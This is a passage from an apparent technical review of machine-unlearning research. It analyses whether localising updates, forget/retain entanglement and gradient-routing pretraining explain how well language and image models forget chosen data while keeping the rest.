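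Even so, the existing methods scored close to chance. On the smaller model with email addresses as the forget set, SimNPO scored 0.515, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit, an editor that builds on ROME, both scored 0.500. SimNPO scored slightly higher, 0.519, when the researchers counted the weights of all six groups as correct, so the little precision it had was not specific to the people it was supposed to forget. The gradient argument suggests that this happens because gradient descent favours weights to which the loss is sensitive, and those need not be the weights in which training stored the data.

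Boglioni and colleagues also built an oracle method, OracleGrad, which runs gradient difference but changes only weights inside the forget mask. Its AUC of 0.915 is high by construction, since no weight outside the mask can change. It might seem that the score should be exactly 1. But suppose a fraction $c$ of the weights in the mask change measurably and the rest do not. The unchanged ones tie with the weights outside, so an AUC based on the size of the change is

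$$c + \tfrac12(1-c) = \frac{1+c}{2}.$$

A value of 0.915 would then mean that about 83% of the mask had changed, though the researchers don't say whether this is the reason.

The same formula gives a low score to a method that changes very few weights, even if all of them are in the mask. A method that changed only 2% of the weights in the mask and none outside it would score 0.51. An AUC near 0.5 can therefore mean either that a method changed weights everywhere or that it changed very few. This weakness matters most for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which only edit selected components. Boglioni and colleagues checked those two within the components each method edits and found no higher precision. SimNPO can change weights throughout the network, so its score of 0.515 is harder to explain this way.

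### The trade-off in LACUNA

The table gives results for email addresses. "Tokens matched" is the percentage of tokens in the correct answer that the model predicts. "Answer probability" is what the model assigns to the whole retained answer. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and its column gives the change in points.

| Model and method | Forget tokens matched | Retain tokens matched | Retain answer probability | MMLU change |
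|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad has the best overall results on both models. On the larger one, MemFlex seems to equal it when judged by matched tokens, but it did substantial damage. The model still ranked every correct token first, though with so little confidence that the probability of a whole retained answer was close to zero.

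SimNPO kept the retained people's details perfectly but damaged the model's general abilities. In the larger model, it lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, whichever kind of detail it removed, while OracleGrad changed the score by at most 1.5 points. SimNPO also lowered the score on the harder set of ARC, a collection of science questions, by 10 to 24 points. The ARC results are less precise, because all the changes are multiples of two points, which suggests samples of only about 50 questions.

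This result is consistent with a benefit from localisation, but it could have other causes, because OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in much more than the location of their updates. They use different forget losses, and Boglioni and colleagues tuned each method separately. On the smaller model, the retain loss had a weight of 1.0 in OracleGrad and 0.01 in SimNPO. On the larger model, SimNPO's learning rate was twice OracleGrad's. OracleGrad also changed at most 15% of the eligible weights, and changing fewer weights might protect general abilities regardless of where those weights are.

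The natural control is to run gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights, with everything else the same. Boglioni and colleagues report neither that run nor one on all the weights. Their comparison therefore shows that a simple loss can work very well inside the right mask, but not how much of the success comes from choosing the right mask. When Lee and colleagues included a random region, the apparent benefit of knowing the location disappeared.

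### Whether the personal data came back

To test how well the removal lasted, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal details they had memorised about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had a detail leaked at least once.

For email addresses, models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. Models unlearned with SimNPO leaked less, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the least. The researchers take this as a sign that less precise unlearning only hides knowledge that precise unlearning would erase.

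The results for the other kinds of detail complicate this. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, although its localisation precision was no better for these numbers than for email addresses. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model, and its precision was 0.500.

Differences in how much the methods had removed before the extra fine-tuning could explain part of the pattern. The table below compares the percentage of forget-set tokens that SimNPO and OracleGrad still matched at that point.

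| Detail removed | SimNPO, 1B | OracleGrad, 1B | SimNPO, 7B | OracleGrad, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Phone number | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Driver's licence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

OracleGrad resisted relearning better for email addresses, where the SimNPO model had forgotten noticeably less before the attack. It had no advantage for the two numerical fields, where the SimNPO model had forgotten nearly everything. Email addresses are also more predictable than licence numbers because they often contain the person's name, so a model may partly guess them. To isolate the effect of location on relearning, the attack would have to start from models that had forgotten equal amounts.

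### Forgetting and keeping the same kind of detail

LACUNA reports, only in its notes and appendices, that some methods unlearned poorly in preliminary experiments when the forget set and the retain set contained the same kind of detail, such as phone numbers from two different groups. The researchers therefore always paired different kinds of detail, so a method might have to forget email addresses while keeping, say, licence numbers.

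Gradient masking had kept the two groups' details in different weights, so shared storage can't have caused the difficulty. Boglioni and colleagues say most about AlphaEdit, which could not selectively forget one group's details when both groups had the same question-and-answer format. More aggressive settings lowered performance on both almost equally. The researchers attribute this to heavily overlapping activations, which the entanglement explanation would predict.

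They give no figures for these preliminary runs and don't say how OracleGrad performed in them. A method restricted to changing the forget mask might have done better. Pairing different kinds of detail also limits the main results. Someone who asks a company to delete their phone number would want the model to keep everyone else's phone numbers, but the retain scores in the main experiments don't measure damage to such adjacent knowledge.

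### Editing where a model looks facts up

Guo and colleagues studied real facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they had no ground truth about where those facts were. Instead, they compared two ways of guessing. Output tracing, their name for methods such as causal tracing, selects components by their effect on the model's final answer. The alternative relies on the distinction between MLPs that look up information about the subject and later components that extract the answer. If unlearning disables only the extraction, the information stays available to any other component that can read it. The researchers therefore expected edits to the lookup stage to last longer. (Guo and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2025; the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.)

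One dataset covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B, and to layer 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers.

Facts in CounterFact have too many possible answers for such probes, so the researchers first found the components that directly affected the answer, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then selected the MLPs that affected the answer mainly through those components.

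They fine-tuned the selected components with losses that inserted a false answer and preserved the other facts and performance on general text. The fact-lookup, output-tracing and random selections all contained the same number of parameters. This comparison isolates the effect of location better than the one between OracleGrad and SimNPO, because the loss stays the same.

Most of the differences appeared only when the researchers changed the format of the question. The next table gives percentages from a task in which the model had to unlearn which athletes play basketball. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model still picked the original sport from four options.

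| Components changed | Basketball facts, original prompt | Other facts | Basketball facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All components | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

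Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. Editing the components it identified removed the facts completely when tested with the original prompt, but the model still gave most of them when asked in another way. The fact-lookup edit generalised much better. Its advantage over changing all components was far smaller, with accuracy of 11.0% against 19.6%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

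The random baseline in this table is unfair, because editing random components did not remove the facts even for the original prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates only for causal tracing, fact lookup and unrestricted editing, and reused the causal tracing values for the random components.

In another task, they reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, the fact-lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits based on the other localisations. This supports choosing the location well more strongly than the basketball results do, although the task replaced facts rather than simply removing them.

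### Relearning and probes in the athlete experiment

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the true sports of half of the same athletes and asked about the other half. The models regained as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after fact-lookup edits. If these figures are plain accuracies, the 20% is no evidence that any of the knowledge survived, since there are only three sports and guessing would give about 33%.

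The comparison with the baselines tests whether localisation itself helps. According to the appendix, fact-lookup edits still performed best, but edits to random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole network were competitive. The large gap between 20% and 63% is therefore mainly evidence that the places chosen by output tracing were bad ones to edit. It is much weaker evidence that editing the lookup layers works better than not localising at all.

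The probe results follow a similar pattern. Probes on the early layers could still recover the original sport with close to 100% accuracy after edits guided by output tracing. They recovered it least often after fact-lookup edits, and they also detected the new sport earlier and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, several baselines performed about as well as fact-lookup edits.

Part of this result is unavoidable. An edit can't alter activations in layers before the edited weights, so if output tracing selects late components, the early layers will still represent the original sport. The researchers had also chosen the lookup layers by finding where probes began to succeed, so it's unsurprising that editing those layers disturbed the probes. Still, the probes confirm that an edit can change a model's answers while the original information remains inside it.

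Several other tests showed little or no difference between locations. All locations performed about equally well on the prompts used for editing, across the four editing tasks. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most locations were also roughly equal on the other tests, apart from a small advantage for fact lookup on multiple-choice questions. Relearning half of those athletes brought back the other half completely, wherever the edit had been. All the athletes had the same true answer, so the model only needed to learn it once, and the recovery is not evidence of hidden knowledge. With CounterFact, the model regained no more than 7% for any location, so the relearning attack was too weak to distinguish between them.

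Guo and colleagues also checked whether the size of the edit could explain their results. Instead of fine-tuning, they trained masks that set chosen weights to zero, and compared locations with the same number of weights zeroed. Fact-lookup masks again generalised better to multiple-choice questions, but there were no significant differences on paraphrased prompts or prompts about neighbouring facts. When about six million weights were zeroed for a set of CounterFact facts, the other methods spread them over both stages, while fact lookup by definition put them all in the lookup MLPs. Those MLPs contained 1.13 billion weights, so the method localises knowledge to a stage of processing, not to the few weights that hold an athlete's sport.

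### Why the results seem to disagree

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they knew the location | Trained the knowledge into chosen value vectors | Trained it into chosen individual weights | Inferred it from probes and interventions |
| Retained facts in the same weights | Yes | Other people's details excluded, general text included | Unknown |
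| Main comparison | Random value vectors, same loss | Other methods with different losses | Other components, same loss |
| Retain loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of relearning | No | Yes | Yes |

Lee and colleagues largely agree with Guo and colleagues that location makes little difference when it is the only thing varied and the test covers the model's outputs immediately after unlearning, in the format used for training. LACUNA is the exception on the immediate trade-off, but it changed the loss and the number of adjustable weights along with the location.

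Separate storage could still be one reason for the better results in LACUNA. Lee and colleagues had trained their target weights on the retain set first, so even a well-placed update could disturb what those weights did for other authors. OracleGrad changed weights that had never received an update from the retained people's data. The retained answers could still depend on those weights, because every weight that is active when the model reads a question can affect its answer, including weights that did not change when the model learned that answer. The difficulty of forgetting some details while keeping others of the same kind suggests that separate storage alone is not enough, at least for methods that can update other weights.

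The retain loss is another possible explanation. Nothing in Lee and colleagues' oracle runs steered them towards the perfect solution inside the target region. OracleGrad trained on retained examples at every stage, which could have pushed it towards changes that left the rest of the model intact. But a retain loss could do the same for a random set of weights, so it does not by itself give the oracle an advantage.

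The studies hardly contradict each other on lasting removal, since Lee and colleagues didn't test it. They found that random value vectors can cancel out stored knowledge, which is compatible with that knowledge returning later, as in the example with two hidden units. Guo and colleagues found that unlearning at badly chosen locations left facts easy to recover, but that unlearning at random locations often did not.

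LACUNA's masks would make these explanations fairly easy to test. The six groups use 30% of the eligible weights, so one could draw a random mask the size of the forget mask (15%) from the other 70%. One could then run gradient difference on the random mask with OracleGrad's settings, stop at the same level of forgetting and repeat the relearning attack. Comparing the results with OracleGrad's would show how much the correct location contributes.

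## Does unlearning do more damage when the forget and retain data resemble each other?

If shared structure makes unlearning harmful, removing knowledge that closely resembles the retained knowledge should do more damage than removing knowledge that does not. Researchers can test this without planting facts in chosen weights, by unlearning different forget sets from the same trained model and comparing the results. They can also keep the forget set fixed and change the method, to see whether a method designed to separate the two kinds of knowledge does less damage.

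Both tests are indirect, because neither changes how much structure the original model shares between the forget and retain data. Forget sets that differ in how closely they resemble the retain data also tend to differ in other ways, and this matters a great deal in the best-known experiment.

### Forget sets at three distances from the centre

Zhao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind, on image classifiers. They wanted forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores, but the score describes a whole set and doesn't specify how to build one. So they averaged the vectors that the trained classifier assigns to the training images, then ranked the images by their distance from that average. They used the 3,000 most distant images as the low-entanglement set, reasoning that these lie apart from the rest of the data, and two groups of 3,000 from further down the ranking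 as the medium and high sets.

On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images, the three forget sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using two network architectures for the latter. Within each setting, all three sets came from the same original model, so differences in training can't explain why the sets differ.

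They tuned each unlearning method for the best tug-of-war score, which measures how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one on the forget, retain and test sets. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on retained images and differ from it on forget images. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set.

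| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
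| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

In all four settings, every method scored lower on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set, a total of 28 combinations of method and setting.

The two relabelling methods, SalUn and random labels, did worst on CIFAR-10. Both train the network to give wrong answers for the forget set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forget image and a retained image have similar vectors, training the network to label the forget image a truck will make it label the retained image a truck too. Retain accuracy would then fall, and fall further the more similar the two sets' vectors are.

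### The score of a model that has unlearned nothing

The first row of the table is a problem for this interpretation. Nobody ran unlearning on that model, so it can't have lost any retained knowledge, yet its score falls from 0.944 to 0.759. With VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the score falls from 0.933 to 0.331.

This happens because unlearning is judged against a retrained model. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the low-entanglement set still classified 95% of those images correctly, compared with 77% for the high-entanglement set. With VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 94% for the low-entanglement set and 33% for the high-entanglement set. The original model therefore nearly matches the retrained one on the low-entanglement set without any unlearning, but it has to forget a lot to match it on the high-entanglement set.

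Choosing images by distance therefore also changed how typical they were, probably because a trained classifier places images it classifies confidently in class clusters far from the centre and ambiguous ones near the middle. The average memorisation score, which measures how much an image's presence in training raises the chance of classifying it correctly, rose from 0.084 in the low set to 0.134 and then 0.390. Memorisation is the other cause of difficulty that Zhao and colleagues identify. They point out that each of the three sets contains images from the whole range of memorisation scores, so entanglement and memorisation are distinct properties. But average entanglement and average memorisation rose together in this experiment, so their effects on the tug-of-war scores can't be separated.

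The entanglement score is also a poor predictor of difficulty across forget sets chosen in different ways. The 3,000 least memorised CIFAR-10 images had an entanglement score of 21,134, about 13 times that of the high-entanglement set, but NegGrad+ scored 0.965 on them, better than on any of the three sets in the table.

### What happened to the retained images

The entanglement explanation makes a prediction about retained knowledge, so retain accuracy tests it better than the combined score does. For SalUn on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy rose with entanglement, the opposite of what the relabelling argument predicts. It was 91.4% with the low-entanglement set, 96.2% with the medium one and nearly 100% with the high one. SalUn scored badly on the high set because it forgot too much, leaving forget accuracy at 41%, compared with 77% for the retrained model. The random-labels method also forgot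 far too much, but it did some real damage as well, with test accuracy of 72%, compared with 84% for the retrained model.

Relabelling's special weakness on CIFAR-10 also did not appear in every test. On CIFAR-100, the score for random labels fell by 0.09 between the low- and high-entanglement sets, while the score for NegGrad+ fell by 0.16. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing forget accuracy in the score with a membership inference attack, which uses the model's confidence to guess whether it trained on an image. The ideal is to match the guesses made for a retrained model. The trend reversed on this version of the score, with SalUn improving from 0.339 to 0.597 as entanglement rose, and random labels from 0.171 to 0.557.

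Unlearning damaged retained knowledge more visibly on Tiny-ImageNet. The next table shows the percentage points of accuracy that ResNet-18 lost on the forget and retain sets, calculated from the reported accuracies. It omits the low-entanglement set, where forget accuracy never dropped below 99%, and NegGrad+ and plain fine-tuning, which did almost no damage on the other two sets.

| Method | Medium, forget | Medium, retain | High, forget | High, retain |
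|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.2 | 9.0 | 31.9 | 19.5 |
| Influence unlearning | 17.2 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 13.1 |
| SalUn | 12.6 | 13.2 | 37.9 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty | 35.0 | 2.0 | 54.1 | 0.7 |

Gradient ascent and SalUn lost more retain accuracy on the high-entanglement set, as expected, but they also forgot much more. For each point of forgetting, gradient ascent lost 0.89 points of retain accuracy on the medium-entanglement set and 0.61 on the high-entanglement set. This ratio fell for all four methods, so by this crude measure, each point of forgetting did less damage when the sets were more entangled.

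The reversal doesn't refute the entanglement explanation. Some accuracies vary by more than ten points between runs, and the researchers tuned the methods for the tug-of-war score rather than for equal forgetting. Memorisation could also account for the reversal. If a network classifies an odd image correctly only because it memorised that image, little of what it learned from other images supports the classification, and a small change may be enough to lose it. A fairer test would compare forget sets with the same spread of memorisation scores but different entanglement, and measure retain accuracy at the same level of forgetting. The experiment shows that existing methods match retraining less well on sets with higher entanglement scores, but not that entanglement raised the retain cost.

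### Two questions in one prompt

Hu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks for language models make unlearning look better than it is, because the forget and retain questions are almost unrelated. Their benchmark, BLUR, therefore mixes the two.

BLUR extends four existing benchmarks, which cover TOFU's invented authors, Harry Potter, hazardous science and 200 famous people. For TOFU, it has 400 prompts that each join a forget question to a retain question, and for Harry Potter it has 200. The Harry Potter retain questions come from ten other fiction series, with 100 questions on each. Those for hazardous science come from seven college subjects, including astronomy and sociology. Earlier work had sharply lowered a model's accuracy by replacing a wrong multiple-choice option with one term from the forget data. Hu and colleagues used lists of terms and sometimes replaced several options.

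Existing methods performed much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks. Plain gradient ascent often matched or beat more recent methods, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from testing on forget and retain data that differed greatly.

This is strong evidence that unlearned models fail on ordinary mixed prompts, but only weak evidence for the entanglement explanation, because Hu and colleagues chose retain questions unrelated to the forget set. For the famous people, they rejected the original benchmark's retain questions as too closely connected and had a language model suggest subjects with no link to any of the 200 people. The knowledge needed for the two halves of a prompt may therefore overlap very little.

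The failure could instead come from how a transformer processes a prompt. Suppose unlearning has trained a model to produce uninformative text whenever Harry Potter's name appears. Through attention, the name can then disrupt the answer to the next question, even if the model stores its knowledge of the other series in separate weights. On this account, the model has learned too broad a trigger. Two questions may also be harder to answer than one. Comparing a forget question followed by a retain question with two retain questions would separate this effect from that of the forget material.

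At least some of the failure seems avoidable. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) reports an unlearning approach that remains effective when a single prompt mixes up to eight forget and retain questions. If a change in training can fix the problem when starting from the same original model, that model's stored knowledge was not inseparably mixed.

BLUR's relearning tests vary resemblance by degrees. After unlearning, the model trains on new text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. For Harry Potter, the most closely related text describes only the character himself, the next covers wizards and magic in general, and the least related is 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. For hazardous science, the middle level is general college biology. Because the unlearned model and the test questions stay the same, a steady increase in recovery from the filler to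 the closely related text would be good evidence that resemblance matters. But recovery measures the return of forgotten knowledge, so it wouldn't show how much retained knowledge the original unlearning had damaged.

### Facts that share a paragraph

A person may want a model to forget their date of birth but keep their professional achievements, and the model may have learned both from the same paragraph. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) tested whether learning them together makes the date harder to remove.

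They used two sets of invented facts. Eval-DU+ contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and TOFU+ contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the same facts in three layouts:

- Each fact had a text of its own.
- All the facts about one person appeared in a single paragraph, with their wording mixed together.
- All the facts about one person appeared in a single paragraph, but each fact had its own sentence.

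The model saw three paraphrases of each text in every layout. For Eval-DU+, the forget set was 100 random facts, so nearly every paragraph with a forget fact also contained facts to keep. Another condition used the models trained on mixed paragraphs but removed everything about ten people, so forget and retain facts no longer shared a paragraph.

They unlearned with gradient ascent and with task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget text until it overfits, multiplies the resulting change in the weights by a constant, and subtracts the result from the original model's weights. Varying the number of steps or the constant gave a trade-off curve between forgetting and retention. They divided all scores by their starting values and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that retained knowledge disappears as fast as the knowledge to be forgotten,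 and an area of 1 would mean no damage to retained knowledge.

The table gives averages over four variants (two methods, each with either one or three phrasings of every forget fact).

| Model and data | One fact per text | Mixed paragraph | One sentence per fact | Whole paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
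| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.64 | 0.54 | – | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.60 | 0.47 | – | 0.53 |

Unlearning was barely selective when the model had learned the target and retained facts from paragraphs that mixed them. In some cases the retained facts disappeared faster than the targets. The same facts were easier to separate when the model had learned them from separate texts, and in Llama most of that advantage remained when the facts shared a paragraph but not a sentence.

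This result is useful because the model has to forget and keep exactly the same facts about the same people in each of the first three columns. A measure of resemblance based on meaning would give the same answer for all three, so the difference must have come from how the model learned the facts. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained on paraphrased biographies stored all the facts about a person in the internal representation of that person's name. If the same happened here, an update that disturbs that representation to remove a birthday would also disturb the career. That would be a clear case of entanglement, but they didn't measure any representations, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

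The layouts also differed in how closely the training text resembled the unlearning text, which stated one fact at a time. The resemblance was close when each fact had its own training text and much weaker when the model had trained on paragraphs. This mismatch might partly explain why gradient ascent was less selective in the paragraph models. The models were also trained separately, so the comparison doesn't hold the original model fixed.

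Removing whole paragraphs avoids both problems because the model and the style of the unlearning text stay the same and only the choice of facts changes. Selectivity improved in every row, but only by 0.03 to 0.08, about a third to a half of the gap between mixed paragraphs and separate texts. The benefit was larger with gradient difference, which also trains on the retained facts. For Llama on TOFU+, the area rose from about 0.47 to between 0.65 and 0.73, at least as good as with separate texts.

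However, the advantage nearly disappears when Llama's results on Eval-DU+ are compared at the same level of forgetting. Once gradient ascent or the task-vector method had reduced the average probability of the forget facts to 0.1, the retained facts had a probability of 0.11 to 0.15, whether unlearning had targeted scattered facts or whole paragraphs. With separate texts, the range was 0.15 to 0.25. On TOFU+, when the forget facts had a probability of 0.05, the retained facts had a probability of 0.04 for scattered facts and 0.06 for whole paragraphs. The part of the study that holds the model fixed therefore supports only a modest effect of shared paragraphs, which depends on the method and the measure.

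Besides resemblance, the number of paraphrases of each fact in the training text affected the trade-off. With gradient ascent, Gemma's area was 0.57 when each fact had one text. It fell to 0.52 when only the forget facts appeared in three paraphrases and rose to 0.69 when only the retained facts did. How firmly the model has learned each set can therefore change the trade-off about as much as whether the facts share a paragraph.

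### Methods that take entanglement into account

If entanglement causes the damage, a method that finds and avoids the shared structure should do less damage. CLUE tries to find and avoid that structure using circuits, and Zhou and colleagues try to do so using projected gradients.

In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) instead vary how strongly they unlearn each example. Their method, EGUP, adds three mechanisms to an existing unlearning loss.

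1. It compares each forget example's vector with the average vector of the retain set. Examples that lie closer to the retained knowledge get a larger weight in the loss.
2. It tracks how far each forget example's representation has moved since unlearning began, and adjusts the effort spent on that example. Liu and colleagues had noticed that unlearning one batch of examples also raised the loss on batches the method hadn't yet reached, so some examples may need little further work when their turn comes.
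3. It estimates when to stop. A separate language model sees a few examples of how a retrained model answers, then writes plausible answers for the rest of the forget set. The loss penalises departures from these answers, which discourages unlearning past the point that retraining would reach.

When the task was to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, adding EGUP to a combination of NPO and gradient difference raised forget quality from 0.0878 to 0.7934 while maintaining utility. The difference between the unlearned model and the retrained model went from borderline to undetectable. Unlearning a seven-billion-parameter Llama model took about 288 seconds, plus 15 seconds to write the stand-in answers.

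The first mechanism gives more weight to forgetting examples that are more entangled with the retained data. This seems to conflict with the entanglement explanation, since if forgetting those examples does the most collateral damage, they should get less weight. Liu and colleagues give them more because they found that more entangled examples also tended to be more strongly memorised, and so needed more forgetting. They use entanglement as a substitute for a memorisation score, which would require retraining the model many times. The weighting's success would therefore be stronger evidence for the role of memorisation than for that of shared structure.

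The headline improvement also comes from all three mechanisms combined. The third, the stand-in answers, could account for much of it on its own, because these answers imitate a retrained model and forget quality measures similarity to one. An experiment could isolate the first mechanism, the entanglement weights, by keeping the other two and comparing the original weights with the same weights shuffled among the examples.

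Huang and colleagues came closest to such an isolating test with their image networks. Results became far worse without the protection for related retained examples, so the protection helped. But protecting retained examples would help against many kinds of damage, including damage from an update that was simply too large.

A method designed to separate two kinds of knowledge could reduce damage even in a model with no unusual entanglement, because it may also take smaller steps, stop sooner, change fewer weights or train more on retained data. A larger improvement on entangled forget sets than on others would be stronger evidence that treating entanglement helped. If the method reduced the damage to retained knowledge equally on both, there would be no reason to credit that treatment.

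Finding that a retain loss helps more at high entanglement can be misleading when the forget sets differ in other ways. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 results on Tiny-ImageNet, the retain loss that NegGrad+ adds to gradient ascent improved the tug-of-war score by 0.03 on the low-entanglement set and 0.38 on the high-entanglement set. But the high-entanglement set also required far more forgetting, so any method that protects retained images had more damage to prevent. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was smaller at high entanglement, at 0.10 compared with 0.17 on the low-entanglement set.

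Changing the forget set also changes how much there is to forget and how firmly the model has learned it, and changing the method changes the updates in several ways at once. A more direct test would hold the data and method fixed and vary how much structure the model shares between the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept.

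## What happens when the same data and methods are applied to less entangled models?

Wybitul and colleagues tested this more directly by training six language models on the same Wikipedia articles, keeping biology more separate from other subjects in some models than in others. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to each model. At the same level of forgetting, the models with more separation lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep, about a quarter as much under two of the methods.

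The less entangled models were built with a training technique that other researchers had developed for storing chosen knowledge in chosen weights. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the technique may change both where a model stores its knowledge of biology and how much structure that knowledge shares with other subjects.

### Choosing which examples train which weights

In ordinary training, every example can update every weight that contributed to the model's prediction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to restrict this. Suppose a hidden unit has activation $a$ on some example, and the developer gives that example a mask value $s$ for that unit. The network then computes

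$$\tilde a = s\,a + (1-s)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant when the network calculates gradients. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient flowing back through the unit shrinks by the factor $s$. With $s = 1$ the example trains the weights behind the unit as usual, and with $s = 0$ it doesn't train them through this unit at all.

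*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking, which computes all gradients as usual and sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. This avoids two drawbacks of blocking the gradient at an activation. Blocking it there cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which distorts their updates, and leaves value vectors unprotected, because their gradients don't pass back through the blocked unit.

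In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each transformer layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. These hold about 4 million weights, less than 2% of the model. They treated three categories of text differently during training.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights updated |
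|---|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Normal | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Biology weights |
| A random 10% of the other text | Biology weights set to zero | Normal | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% of the other text | Normal | Normal | All weights |

The biology articles can therefore add knowledge only to the biology weights. The random 10% trains the rest of the network to work without those weights. But the biology weights also hold other knowledge, because most of the other text updates them.

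### What happens to unlabelled biology

Wikipedia's topic labels apply to whole articles, so an article on medicine can contain a good deal of biology that trains every weight. Cloud and colleagues found that this weakens the separation less than expected. They proposed an explanation called absorption, in which training on labelled examples creates useful features in the reserved weights. These weights are also active on unlabelled examples, where the same features improve the predictions and leave less error to correct. The rest of the network therefore learns less of the same material.

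Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the amount left unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues also compared the gradients from unlabelled Spanish and English text. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the Spanish weights than English text did, as absorption predicts, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

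Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used a related method that gives each hazardous subject its own small module. They removed the labels from half of the training data, trained on all of it, and then deleted the modules. On the removed subjects, the remaining model performed as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% for models trained without the labelled hazardous text. Roland and colleagues attribute this result to absorption but say that nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. They removed labels at random, and they name non-random labelling errors as an open question.

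Most of this evidence comes from small models. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to five billion parameters, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with eight billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.

### Removing biology by deleting weights

Shilov and colleagues used masking to remove knowledge. After training, they set the biology weights to zero and compared the resulting model with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

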